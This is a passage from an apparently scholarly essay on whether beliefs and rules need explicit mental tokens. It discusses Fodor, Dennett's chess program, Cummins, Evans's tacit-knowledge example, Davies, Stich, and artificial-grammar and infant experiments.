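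Dennett described the chess program in a review of Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a rival program had criticised it by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This is usually a mistake, because the opponent can bring weaker pieces into play while attacking the queen and forcing her to move again. The remark was useful to the program's opponents, who could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. But according to Dennett, none of the program's many levels of explicit representation contained anything that meant roughly *I should get my queen out early*. He saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between people's beliefs and the processes in their heads.

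Fodor could not reply that the belief was merely dispositional, like the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, because Dennett's program played by the principle about the queen in actual games and was not just ready to form the thought if somebody raised the subject. Fodor also considered replying that the program must at least contain tokens of the more detailed rules that produce this style of play, but he rejected this because an engineer could hard-wire those rules too.

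Fodor relied instead on his distinction between program and data. "Get the queen out early" belongs to the program, and he assumed that Dennett's machine never consulted it. But the machine calculates with actual and possible positions of the pieces, so it must have tokens of those positions. Fodor said that if it didn't, the representational theory would be false of that machine.

We can test whether the principle is a rule or an untokened belief by asking, as with the woman's belief about umbrellas, whether it combines with other desires. Someone who believes that queens should come out early will approve when others do it. She will recommend it if she is coaching a beginner, and avoid bringing her own queen out early if she wants to let a child win. Dennett's program, as far as anyone has described it, only chooses moves. The principle about queens affects those choices but doesn't combine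 with other goals or information. That is a good reason to call it a rule, whether or not anyone has found a token of it, so Fodor's reply succeeds as a defence of his claim.

On Fodor's view, Dennett's designer could describe the chess program in terms of a belief and predict its behavior successfully, even though no thought about getting the queen out early ever occurred in the machine. Yet Fodor's case for believing in beliefs began from how well everyday psychology predicts what people do. If a description can predict well without a corresponding token, the success of everyday psychology is weaker evidence for tokens than he needed.

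How much weaker it is depends on the range of behaviour the description predicts. The remark about the queen lets us predict little more than that the queen will be out where an opponent can attack it. But if we know that a woman believes it will rain, we can predict what she will carry, what she will say to her neighbour and whether she will hang out the washing. An executed rule is much less likely to underlie a description that predicts so much.

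### Four ways to build it

In the passage, Dennett doesn't name the program or its designer, or explain how the program came to play as it did. In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), Cummins described several programs that would have prompted the same remark, and he called each one CHESS.

One version of CHESS contains the instruction *whenever circumstance C obtains, construct the goal of deploying the currently highest-rated piece*. C regularly obtains near the start of a game, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, so CHESS regularly constructs the goal *deploy the queen*. The instruction doesn't mention queens, but the running program contains an explicit token that helps to bring the queen out, as Fodor's first clause requires. Cummins thought this version boring and assumed that Dennett meant something else. But this version shows that we have to look for tokens in the running system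 as well as in the text of its program. Even here, the token means only *deploy the queen*, and the queen comes out early because C obtains early.

In another version, the program includes the instruction *if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen*, and CHESS executes it without representing it. The two clauses now apply to different parts of the machine. CHESS must have tokens of the position and of the fact that it is early in the game, because the instruction operates on these, but it doesn't need a token of the instruction itself.

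The early queen might also be a side effect. Suppose a designer wants to keep the queen at home, so she has CHESS evaluate moves with the lowest-rated pieces first and consider higher-rated pieces only if it finds no acceptable move. She wrote the scoring mainly for the middle and end of the game, so it favors aggressive moves. These are hard to make in the opening, so the pawns and knights score badly and CHESS gets to the queen far too soon. In this version, "get the queen out early" isn't even a rule that CHESS executes. CHESS executes a rule about the order of the pieces and another about scores, and its play merely conforms to the designer's description. Fodor's claim requires tokens of positions, moves and scores, but none about where the queen should be.

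Cummins calls information of this kind *control-implicit*, because it lies in the order of a program's steps. Another of his examples is a harder case for Fodor, because the information is an ordinary fact rather than a rule. A program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even though its memory may contain no token of this.

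Fodor could say that the program's place in its list of instructions is the token. But that place equally carries the information that the program has completed every other step leading to it, so it is hard to see how it could be a token of the fact about the power supply in particular. He would do better to deny that the program believes the power supply is working. All the program can do with the information is go on to the capacitors. If a later reading suggested that the supply had failed, the program would have nothing to compare the reading with and nothing to correct. So the example clearly shows that information can affect what a program does without being tokened, but it is less clear that it shows this for belief.

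In Cummins's last version, the cause lies partly outside the machine. He compares the case to directions from your house to his that say only when to turn left or right and how many houses to count. Following them gets you there, but they don't state where he lives, and you couldn't work it out from them without a map or a walk. In the chess example, CHESS uses rather poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents respond in similar ways, and CHESS has to bring out its queen to protect its knights. Cummins says that bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal. CHESS would stop doing it if its opponents played differently, even if the program stayed the same.

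The designer's remark would be equally useful about all four machines, at least when they play good opponents, though only the machine that constructs the goal has a token about deploying the queen. This is good evidence for Dennett's view that we can usefully talk about a machine's beliefs without knowing how it works internally. It is also a reason not to infer anything about a machine's internal workings from such talk.

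### Explaining by function instead of by cause

In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) tries to defend Dennett's attributions of belief and desire as more than useful. Chandler thinks such an attribution can explain behaviour either by picking out an inner cause, as Fodor assumed it must, or by identifying what the behaviour is for. Certain fungi produce a small loop that strangles a roundworm when it rubs against them. Something in the fungus registers the contact, but nothing in it is a token of wanting to kill the worm. Chandler says the fungus still wants to kill the worm, because killing it is the loop's function.

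Suppose an organism has a trait whose function is to bring about some outcome, and the trait works only in certain circumstances. If no internal state has the function of triggering the trait in just those circumstances, the organism tacitly desires the outcome and tacitly believes that those circumstances hold. Planets don't tacitly believe Kepler's laws, because their motion has no function. Chandler therefore describes the chess program as having a tacit desire to bring its queen out, whereas Fodor and Cummins had discussed a piece of know-how.

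Chandler's account doesn't fit the example very well. Chandler takes Cummins's version with the misplaced aggression and says that its designer built it to bring the queen out early, but Cummins had imagined a designer who was trying to prevent this. Bringing the queen out early is then an accident and not the program's function, so by Chandler's own definition the program has no desire to do it. The version that executes a queen rule does have that desire, since somebody put the rule there for that purpose. So the definition doesn't cover all the cases in which the designer's remark was useful.

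Chandler's argument doesn't refute Fodor's first clause either. Chandler concludes that beliefs are never internal states and never cause behaviour. He compares them to an organism's tendency to sink when its pouch is full of lead, and points out that the lead is not the tendency. That is true, but the lead makes the organism sink, and Fodor was asking about the internal state that plays the same causal role in behaviour. Chandler's account can't show that a belief can cause behaviour without a token, because it says that no belief causes anything. It also implies that the woman's belief that it will rain doesn't cause her to take her umbrella, which is a serious drawback to using the account to defend the chess program's desire.

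### What makes information a belief

Cummins agrees with Dennett that we may describe a system in terms of contents it does not token, and he thinks such descriptions are essential to explaining what it does. But he denies that they describe beliefs, even tacit ones. A rubber band executes the rule *if pulled, then stretch*, but nobody says it knows how to stretch. In his view, CHESS likewise executes its queen rule without believing it.

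He says information counts as knowledge or belief only if the system has a representation of it that is available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment in the light of evidence. CHESS's representation of the board largely meets these conditions. The program uses it to work out what would follow from a move, and if CHESS can learn, evidence could bear on it too. The queen rule doesn't meet them, because CHESS can't reason from it or assess whether it is true.

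Using all three of these conditions to test Fodor's claim would be circular, because the first already requires a representation. The other two can be checked without assuming one. Cummins thinks they will fail wherever the first does. On his view, rules that a system only executes are not available for reasoning or assessment, for "the simple reason that they are not represented to the system at all".

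He is more convincing about reasoning than about evidence. Suppose a version of CHESS lowers the score of any type of move that often comes before a defeat. After a few hundred losses, it stops bringing its queen out early. The evidence has changed how it plays, although it never had a token of the queen rule to assess. Something similar happens when engineers train a neural network to play chess. One could reply that assessing a claim means weighing it against other claims, which adjusting a score does not do. But then the condition about evidence becomes another condition about reasoning. An executed rule cannot serve as a premise alongside other information, for purposes that nobody built it to serve.

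Cummins's example of a household appliance that won't start makes the difference clearer. Most people who have this problem know something like this:

- (B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start.

They want it to start, they remember (B), and they work out that they should check the plug. An experienced repairer doesn't work anything out. She acts according to a different rule:

- (R) If the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in.

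Cummins imagines building (R) into FIXIT, a program that diagnoses faults. FIXIT is a *production system*, a program made up of rules that each have a condition and an action. When something in its working memory matches a rule's condition, it performs that rule's action. He notes that (R) needs a small correction to stop FIXIT from checking the plug forever. The rule should apply only if FIXIT has not already checked the plug, and after checking, FIXIT should write *plug checked* in its working memory. So even a program that acts by executing rules needs tokens, in this case to keep track of what it has done.

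He expects a system that works from (B) to be slower than one that works from (R), because it has to make an inference, and he expects the two to make different sorts of errors. He doesn't list the errors, but some are easy to guess. A system with only (B) might remember it and still fail to infer that it should look at the plug, while a system with only (R) might look for a plug on a battery-powered torch. The system with only (R) also couldn't answer if asked how to keep a dangerous machine from starting, whereas anyone who believes (B) can see that unplugging it would work.

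These differences in speed and error are evidence about what a system knows, but they don't directly reveal whether it represents (R). Cummins distinguishes two ways FIXIT might have (R). It might hold the rule in memory and consult it, in which case he thinks it knows what to do, or it might execute (R) as an instruction, in which case he thinks it doesn't. Both ways skip the inference from (B), so both should be quick, and someone using either would look for a plug on the torch. Consulting a stored rule presumably takes some extra time, but Cummins gives no reason to think it would take as long as working out what to do from (B). So if a psychologist found that experts were faster than novices and made different mistakes, that would be good evidence that the experts no longer reason from (B), but hardly any evidence about whether they consult a rule.

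### A token for the interpreter

Suppose the program for the version of CHESS with the queen rule is stored on a computer's disk. The disk then holds an explicit token of *if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen*. The token also affects play. If somebody changes "queen" to "knight" in that line, the machine will bring out a knight. So it seems that CHESS has a token of the queen rule after all, and that the rule belongs among its thoughts.

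Cummins thinks this confuses two systems running on one machine. An *interpreter* is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. The disk file is data for the interpreter, which reads the line about the queen and carries it out. CHESS has the board as its data and never reads the line. A hard-wired version of CHESS would have no such file, and nothing in the machine would represent the rule. But the two versions would play identical chess and have the same information about the board, so it would be odd if only one of them thought it should get its queen out early.

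The example shows that Fodor's test needs to be more precise. The computer with the disk does consult the rule as one of its steps, thousands of times a game. The test gives the right answer only if we ask whether the *chess player* consults the rule. Dennett's own definition of explicit representation, which Chandler quotes from a 1982 paper, has a similar gap. It requires a physically structured object in the functionally relevant place, with a mechanism for reading it. The interpreter is such a mechanism, so whether the rule is explicit depends on which system's functions are relevant.

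We therefore need a way to tell where one system ends and another begins, and Cummins's conditions for belief provide one. The part of the machine that compares moves can use the position of a bishop as a premise, but not the line about the queen, because nothing passes the text of the program to it. If a programmer let CHESS look up its own instructions, detect that it kept losing with its queen out, and rewrite the line, the same marks would become a representation for CHESS too. Cummins says much the same about production systems, where the difference between a rule in memory and an instruction matters only if we want the system to alter its own productions, which then have to be in memory.

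This makes evidence from intervention harder to interpret. Editing the line on the disk changes one specific behaviour and leaves the rest unchanged, as we would expect if the line were the token of a belief. To find out whether it is one, an investigator would also have to check what else in the system can use the line.

The interpreter also raises the Tortoise's regress. It reads the rules of CHESS by executing rules of its own. Another interpreter could read those, but the series has to end in hardware whose rules nothing reads. Cummins concludes that what a system knows can affect its behaviour only because of the instructions it executes, and that the more basic explanations in cognitive science are therefore those that mention these instructions. Fodor could accept this, but his motto is about what has to have a token, and readers can easily overlook how much behaviour also depends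 on instructions that don't need one.

### Symbols that are nobody's belief

In Fodor's shoe-tying story, the symbols for finger movements are explicit tokens without corresponding beliefs. Aydede gives the example of a multiplication program, whose steps the computer translates into machine language. All the operations in machine language are on 1s and 0s, and there is no obvious way to match them with the numbers the user typed in.

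Suppose a simple binary multiplier computes 6 times 5, or 110 times 101. It shifts 110 two places to the left to get 11000, a token of the number 24, and then adds 110 to get 11110, or 30. The token of 24 is as explicit as a token can be, and the answer depends on it. But if a person had a circuit like this in her head and used it to multiply 6 by 5, we would not say that she had thought about 24. She would sincerely deny it, and she couldn't use the 24 to answer any other question.

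Philosophers call such processes *subpersonal*, meaning that parts of a person's nervous system carry them out, rather than the person herself. Fodor sometimes pictured an intelligent ability as a hierarchy of symbol processors. At the top is a task such as making a plan, and at the bottom are operations so simple that they take no intelligence, such as copying or deleting a symbol. Only the states near the top are likely to correspond to what we ordinarily call beliefs or desires.

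This is consistent with his first clause, which doesn't imply that every token is a belief. He also saw no reason why a scientific category should exactly match an everyday one. For example, molecular physics supports our ordinary distinction between liquids and solids, even though its closest category to liquids includes glass.

Something still has to distinguish a person's beliefs from the other tokens in her head. Aydede says that the person herself must stand in the right computational relation to a token for it to be a belief. The 24 is in her head but not in her belief box. His answer is correct but doesn't specify the right relation. Cummins's conditions describe part of it. The 24 is available only to the adder, so it can't serve as a premise in the person's reasoning.

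So finding tokens that affect behaviour would not be enough to vindicate Fodor. Dennett (1988), in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, asked where Fodor would place someone who accepts that there are inner states with both meanings and effects, but thinks they are not enough like beliefs and desires to support everyday psychology. He compared beliefs with the genes of classical genetics. Biologists learned a great deal by assuming that each gene was a definite stretch of DNA, including enough mismatches to raise doubts about whether classical genes existed at all. If every token in a person's head were like the 24 in the multiplier, she would have many explicit representations, but the theory that her beliefs act through them would still be false.

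## Tacit knowledge: a common cause without a token

English speakers say "a big red umbrella" and find "a red big umbrella" odd, but most of them couldn't state a rule about the order of adjectives. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers know the rules of their language, and that this knowledge guides what they say. Philosophers call it *tacit knowledge*. A speaker who has it is supposed to do more than conform to the rule, because something in her that corresponds to the rule helps to produce her speech. On Gareth Evans's and Martin Davies's versions of the idea, she doesn't need a token of the rule. If they are right, and if tacit knowledge is an attitude like belief, then Fodor was wrong, because content can cause behaviour without an explicit token.

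### Quine's Danish schoolboys

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, doubted that there was any clear middle position of this kind. He imagined two grammars of English that generate exactly the same infinite set of sentences. One draws heavily on the Latin grammarians, and the other is a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. In his example, boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike.

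Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, but each *guides* only half of them. For Quine, guiding is causal, and a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. Native speakers of English fit both grammars, but in his view neither guides them.

Chomsky thought that one of the grammars could still be the native speaker's own. What would make it hers? Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Speakers accept the sentence whichever division is correct. Quine pointed out that asking them which division is the real one wouldn't help, because the linguists don't yet know what they mean by the question.

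Quine didn't think the problem was hopeless. He granted that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since there is no limit to the sentences they can produce. He also suggested that two speakers with different implicit rules might be disposed to accept different transformations or inferences. But he insisted that a difference in rules must show up in observable behaviour beyond the speakers' judgements about which strings are grammatical.

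Chomsky replied that scientists often have data that fit more than one theory, and look for further evidence to decide between them. Most philosophers think he answered Quine adequately, although King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he didn't. Chomsky was surely right that linguists may use any evidence they can find. But evidence can favour one grammar over another only if some fact about the speaker would make the first true of her and the second false, and Quine wanted to know what kind of fact this is.

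### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans, a British philosopher, proposed an answer in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). His example is a tiny language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". So *Fa* means that John is bald.

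We can give the meanings of the sentences in two ways. One is a list of 100 entries, one for each sentence. The other is a word-based theory with 21 entries. Ten give what the names stand for, ten give what the predicates mean, and the last is the rule that a predicate combined with a name means that the thing named has the property in question. Both give the same meanings for all 100 sentences. Since the language is finite, a speaker could also have memorised every sentence, so we can't argue, as we can with English, that she must have learned it by its parts.

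Suppose Lisa did memorise every sentence. She has 100 separate dispositions, each to take one sentence to mean what it does. Wendy has a disposition for each of the 20 words and a way of combining them. They understand every sentence in the same way, so how do they differ?

Wendy and Lisa both understand all ten sentences, so both are disposed to take any sentence containing *a* to be about John. To distinguish them, Evans took a disposition to be an underlying state that explains what someone does, rather than just a true statement about what she would do. A single state helps to explain why Wendy takes each of the ten sentences to be about John, whereas in Lisa a different state explains this for each sentence.

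If one of Lisa's states fails, she stops understanding only one of the 100 sentences, whereas if Wendy's state for *a* fails, she stops understanding all ten sentences about John. If Wendy's states for *a* and *F* both fail, she stops understanding 19 sentences rather than 20, because *Fa* contains both words. If she lost her way of combining words, she would not understand any sentence in the language.

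Lisa could also lose exactly the ten sentences about John, but only through ten separate failures. If ten of her hundred states failed at random, the chance that the ten sentences would all share a word is about one in 870 billion. So if a patient with a brain injury lost every sentence containing *a* and no others, we would have good evidence that she was like Wendy.

They also learn differently. Suppose the language gains an eleventh name, *k*, and a teacher explains that *Fk* means that Kate is bald. Wendy can now work out what the other nine new sentences mean, but Lisa needs a lesson for each. Lisa also needed to learn all 100 sentences of the original language. If Wendy had started with only her way of combining words, she could in principle have learned that language from ten sentences, such as *Fa*, *Gb*, *Hc* and so on up to *Oj*, because each of the 20 words appears in one of them.

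Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Lisa might have a learning mechanism that responds to one lesson about *k* by storing ten new entries. She would then learn as Wendy does but still forget one sentence at a time. An investigator should therefore look at both learning and loss.

Evans's example meets Quine's demand well. Lisa and Wendy differ in observable ways beyond which strings they accept. These differences also clarify what it would mean for one description to be right. The word-based theory is true of Wendy because the causes inside her are organised as it describes.

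This doesn't yet show that Wendy has a state with the content "*a* stands for John". In *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, Wright (1986) distinguishes two ways to understand such a theory. It might list things that speakers implicitly believe, or it might describe their dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, which is the view he finds in Evans. On the second view, the linguist needs a sentence about what *a* stands for in order to describe Wendy, but Wendy need not have a state with the same content.

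### Davies's three conditions

Davies, who also argued that thinkers must have a language of thought, turned Evans's idea into a general account of tacit knowledge. In 1990 he asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) sets out Davies's account as three conditions in *What Do Large Language Models Know*.

The condition of *semantic description* requires the system's inputs and outputs to represent or register something. When Wendy hears *Fa*, the input is a sentence about John, and the output is her judgement that John is bald. Lisa also meets this condition. A planet doesn't, because its position at one moment isn't about anything, so planets have no tacit knowledge of Kepler's laws. Describing the inputs and outputs by their meanings also reveals patterns among them. For example, ten of the sentences are about John, and ten mean that someone is bald.

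The main condition, *causal systematicity*, requires the causes inside the system to match such a pattern. Davies asks whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all the transitions that share the pattern. Wendy's state for *a* is a common factor for the ten sentences about John. Lisa has no such factor, so she merely conforms to the rule that *a* stands for John.

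A system is causally systematic only relative to a particular pattern. We could imagine a third speaker, Nina, who has a separate mechanism for each name, containing a list of ten complete sentences. A single failure could make her lose every sentence about John, but not every sentence about baldness, because those are spread over ten lists. She tacitly knows something about the names but nothing comparable about the predicates. We therefore need to say which rules we mean when we ask whether a speaker has tacit knowledge of a language.

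Budding points out that interventions can distinguish these cases even when ordinary behaviour can't. Suppose a surgeon altered the part of Wendy's brain that links *a* to John so that it linked *a* to Harry. Wendy would then misunderstand ten sentences in the same way. To produce this result in Lisa, the surgeon would have to alter ten different states.

Davies's last condition is *syntactic structure*, a term he uses in a special sense. Inputs that share a meaning must also share a physical property, and that property must determine how the system processes them. The ten sentences about John all contain the sound *a*, and Wendy's common factor responds to that sound. Without such a property, nothing would direct those ten sentences, and only those, to the same mechanism. Lisa hears the sound too, but responds only to whole sentences.

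This condition makes Davies's account resemble Fodor's. Something in Wendy has to register that the word *a* has occurred, so there is plausibly a token for the common factor to work on. But she needs no token of the rule that *a* stands for John. Fodor would say that her data are explicit and her program isn't. Davies's conditions also improve on Fodor's description of an executed rule, because they specify what an investigator should look for to distinguish executing a rule from merely conforming to it.

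### Why Davies excluded many neural networks

Davies denied that networks with *distributed representations* could meet his conditions. In such a network, a pattern of activity across many units represents a word, and each unit helps represent many words. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had argued that these patterns change with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" would differ from the one in "drinking coffee".

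If a network of this kind learned Evans's language, it might have ten slightly different patterns for *a*, one for each predicate that can accompany it. Davies reasoned that the ten inputs would share no property that could direct them to one mechanism. The condition of syntactic structure would fail, so the network couldn't be causally systematic. However well it interpreted the sentences, it would have no tacit knowledge of what *a* stands for.

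No two people pronounce a word in exactly the same way, yet Wendy still recognises it, so the property the sounds share must be something like falling within a certain range. If ranges count for Wendy, they should also count for patterns in a network, as long as one mechanism in the network responds to everything within the range and to little else. Budding relaxes Davies's condition in roughly this way and argues that large language models meet the weaker version. There has to be some limit on which shared properties count, though, because any ten patterns share the property of being one of those ten. If that were enough, the condition would exclude nothing.

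Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects instead that Davies's test groups distributed networks with look-up tables, which, like Lisa, store an output for each input. This grouping seems wrong because a trained network often gives sensible outputs for inputs that were not in its training data, while a look-up table has no entry for them. Something in the network must connect similar cases, even if it isn't a separate component for each rule.

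Schröder suggests changing the test, and links his version to the idea that one physical structure can give a thing several dispositions. Copper, for example, conducts both electricity and heat well, mainly because some of its electrons can move freely. It really has both dispositions, but it doesn't have a separate part for each. A network might likewise follow many rules because of a single set of weights, without having a separate mechanism for any of them. Schröder concludes that an implicit rule could be psychologically real without having effects of its own.

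This would be a good defence of the claim that such networks have rules, but it isn't an objection to Fodor, whose first clause is about contents that cause behaviour. A rule that is real but has no effects of its own can't be an example of a content that causes something without a token. The hard case for Fodor is a system like Wendy, where a separate mechanism has its own effects.

### Is it the content that causes?

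There is a good case that what Wendy understands depends causally on the content of her state for *a*. If we say that she takes *a* to stand for John, we can explain all ten judgements and why they would disappear together. Someone who knew only that the surgeon's intervention changed what *a* stands for from John to Harry could also predict all ten of Wendy's mistakes, without knowing anything about her neurons.

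Fodor's own view strengthens the case. He holds that content is causally responsible for behaviour when a psychological law connects the two. This generalisation looks like such a law: if a speaker takes name N to stand for someone and predicate P to mean having some property, then, other things being equal, she takes the sentence that combines P with N to mean that this person has that property. It applies to any name and predicate, just as his generalisation about wants and beliefs applies to any P and Q. If a law of this kind is enough to make the content of a desire causally responsible for an action, it's hard to see why it isn't enough for the content of tacit knowledge.

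One could object that a neuroscientist could explain everything Wendy does without mentioning John. But a neuroscientist could also explain everything tokens do without mentioning what they mean, and Fodor still thought their content had a causal role.

Fodor could save his first clause by counting Wendy's state for *a* as an explicit token, but he would then lose the distinction between program and data that he used to answer Dennett's example of the chess program. Although it is a particular physical state, and we are supposing that it carries the content "*a* stands for John", nothing in Wendy reads it. It simply takes her from hearing a word to thinking of a person, just as the wire from the P-detector takes a machine from P to Q. If that makes it a token, then any executed rule with a mechanism of its own has a token too, and Fodor's second clause would no longer be very informative.

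A better defence is to say that Wendy's state isn't a belief or any other propositional attitude, so the first clause doesn't apply to it. Stich (1978) gives reasons for thinking so in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, where he uses the term *subdoxastic states* for psychological states that help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves.

One of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people two copies of a pattern of random black and white dots, one to each eye. When he moved a section of one copy sideways, people saw that section in front of the rest or behind it. To produce this impression, the visual system must register the offset between corresponding dots in the two images. People come to believe that some dots look nearer than others, but they have no beliefs about the offsets that led to this belief.

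Stich thinks that two features distinguish beliefs from such states. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, and they can use it in an enormous range of inferences. Fodor couldn't rely much on awareness, since he thought that a large part of the mind's contents was unconscious. Awareness is also hard to apply as a test in another of Stich's examples. In experiments by Eckhard Hess, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, though they generally couldn't say how the photographs differed. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich still doubts that they believed the pupils were larger before being asked, mainly because they couldn't have used this information in other reasoning.

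Inference is thus the more useful test, and Stich's comparison between a linguist and an ordinary speaker shows how it works. He supposes that every competent speaker stores a certain grammatical rule. An ordinary speaker might come to believe that if this rule is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, even though she stores the rule and uses it whenever she talks. A linguist who also *believed* that it was a rule of English would probably draw the conclusion at once. If new evidence persuaded the linguist that it wasn't one, she would withdraw the conclusion but presumably go on talking exactly as before.

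Evans made a similar point about purposes. A rat that has learned to avoid a food that made it sick can use what it learned only to avoid that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also warn a friend about it or feed it to an enemy. The states in Evans's theory are like the rat's because they serve only one purpose, using the language.

We have to be careful in applying this to Wendy, because she may well also believe that *a* stands for John. Most people know whom their friends' names stand for, and they can use this knowledge to address a letter. But that belief would be additional to the state Evans described. If she had only that state, she would understand *Fa* but could not use the fact that *a* stands for John as a premise in any other reasoning. Cummins's test for belief would give the same result.

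Gilbert Harman would disagree. Stich reports that Harman thought inference takes place only between beliefs and that perception involves inference from the start, so even the stimulation of the retina counts as a belief. Stich agrees that perception may well involve inference, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in inference. This seems the better choice, because if we called all these states beliefs, we would still need another word for the ones people can use in reasoning about almost anything.

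So Stich and Evans give Fodor a good reason to deny that Wendy's state is an attitude. The reason isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on whether the state has a token. The visual system may well have tokens that represent the distances in Julesz's experiment, but on Stich's view those tokens still aren't beliefs.

Their objections are weaker against the claim that the *content* of Wendy's state makes a difference. Stich himself accepts that subdoxastic states represent things. He holds that a state represents that something is so to the extent that it resembles the corresponding belief in its causes, its effects or its role in inference, with no minimum degree of resemblance required. By this standard, Wendy's state represents, to some degree, that *a* stands for John, since it leads her to many of the judgements that the belief would.

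If that were enough for intentional causation, Fodor's first clause would be false. His second clause would still hold, because it says only that rules *may* operate without tokens, as Wendy's does. But although Wendy's state affects what she judges, and its effects would stop together if she lost it, it can't combine with her beliefs and desires to produce new kinds of action. This limited resemblance to belief isn't enough to refute a claim about beliefs and desires.

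To refute the first clause, we would need a common factor that affects what the system says, plans and infers across many unrelated tasks, and that changes when the system gets evidence against it, even though no other part of the system reads it. Davies's definition allows such a factor, since one mechanism can have many effects. But the earlier argument from flexibility suggests that a system with such a wide range of abilities is more likely to have a stored item that its other parts can read.

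## Experiments on people: following a rule and representing it

Evans expected tacit knowledge to show up in what people learn and lose together, and Cummins expected people who act on a built-in rule to differ in speed and errors from people who work things out. Neither ran an experiment, but psychologists have run many that bear on the issue, usually to answer other questions, such as whether people can learn rules unconsciously or whether prejudices are beliefs.

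### Judging strings of letters

In *Implicit learning of artificial grammars* (1967), the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters, without telling them that the strings followed rules. He had generated the strings with a finite-state grammar, which specifies which letters a string can start with, which can come next at each point, and where the string can stop. A simpler grammar than Reber's might require a string to start with T, continue with one or more Ps, and end with S, so that TPS and TPPPS are grammatical but PTS isn't. Reber then told the participants that there were rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They were right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though they could say very little about the rules.

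Reber thought his participants had unconsciously abstracted the grammar. If so, they may have represented its rules or only executed them. Their inability to state the rules doesn't settle which, because a rule that nobody can report may still have a token. To report a rule, a person needs words for it, and the parts of her brain that produce speech need access to its token. If the token were available only to the process that judges strings, it would affect her judgements, but she couldn't report the rule.

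How much people can report also depends on how the experimenter asks. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992) point out in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* that researchers who think some of this knowledge always stays unconscious typically ask people to describe what they know, while their critics use recognition tests. Someone who can't think of any rule may still recognise that she has seen P followed by S.

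This kind of recognition might be most of what the task requires. In the toy grammar, PPS is ungrammatical, but both of its letter pairs occur in grammatical strings. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) built test strings from valid pairs in the wrong places. People were extremely poor at judging these strings, though still better than chance. In another experiment in the paper, the pairs people could recognise seemed enough to account for their scores on a standard test of grammaticality. On this account, participants have plenty of tokened representations, but of letter pairs rather than the grammar's rules, so their judgements mostly just conform to the grammar.

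People with amnesia made it possible to test whether the judgements depend on conscious memory, because they remember little of what has recently happened to them but can still acquire some skills. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (Knowlton, Ramus and Squire, 1992) compared 13 amnesic patients with 14 other people. The patients judged new strings as well as the others did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

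This is decent evidence that people can judge new strings without consciously remembering the ones they studied. It isn't evidence for or against tokens, because the patients must have stored something, and the result is the same whether they stored a rule, a set of letter pairs or a change in how they process letters. The groups were also small, so a modest difference between them could easily have gone unnoticed.

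Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial grammar learning depends on implicit acquisition of both abstract and exemplar-specific information*, tried to separate the effect of rules from that of fragments. They varied whether a test string obeyed the grammar independently of its "chunk strength", roughly how often its fragments had appeared in training. Each had an independent effect, both in patients and in the comparison group. Both groups also did better than chance when the experimenters switched to a different set of letters. For example, someone trained on TPPPS might accept MRRRK. Familiarity with letter pairs can't explain this result, because all the pairs are new.

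But in *Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?*, Channon, Shanks and colleagues (2002) found that neither amnesic patients nor controls learned an abstract rule. They used a "biconditional" grammar, in which each letter in the first half of a string fixes the letter at the matching place in the second half. The rule doesn't affect which letters are adjacent, so they could vary whether a string followed the rule separately from whether it contained familiar letter pairs. Both groups tended to accept strings made of familiar pairs, but the patients did so less, which casts doubt on the claim that their implicit learning is intact.

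So it is uncertain how often people in these experiments learn rules at all. Even when they do, the usual task only requires them to accept or reject strings, which they could do by executing a rule without representing it. In a more demanding task in 1995, Zoltan Dienes and colleagues trained people on two grammars and then asked them to pick out strings that fitted only one of them. People could do this even when they thought they were guessing. They may have consulted one rule and ignored the other, but switching between two built-in routines would have the same effect.

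### Infants and patterns of syllables

The clearest evidence that people can apply a pattern to completely new items was supposed to come from infants. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played infants a couple of minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na", and others heard ABA sentences. The researchers then played them 12 sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long they looked towards the source of the sound. In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer for sentences with the pattern they had not heard before.

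The infants couldn't have done this by remembering which syllables follow which, since they had never heard "wo" or "fe" in the experiment. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can extract algebra-like rules, which relate placeholders that any syllable can fill.

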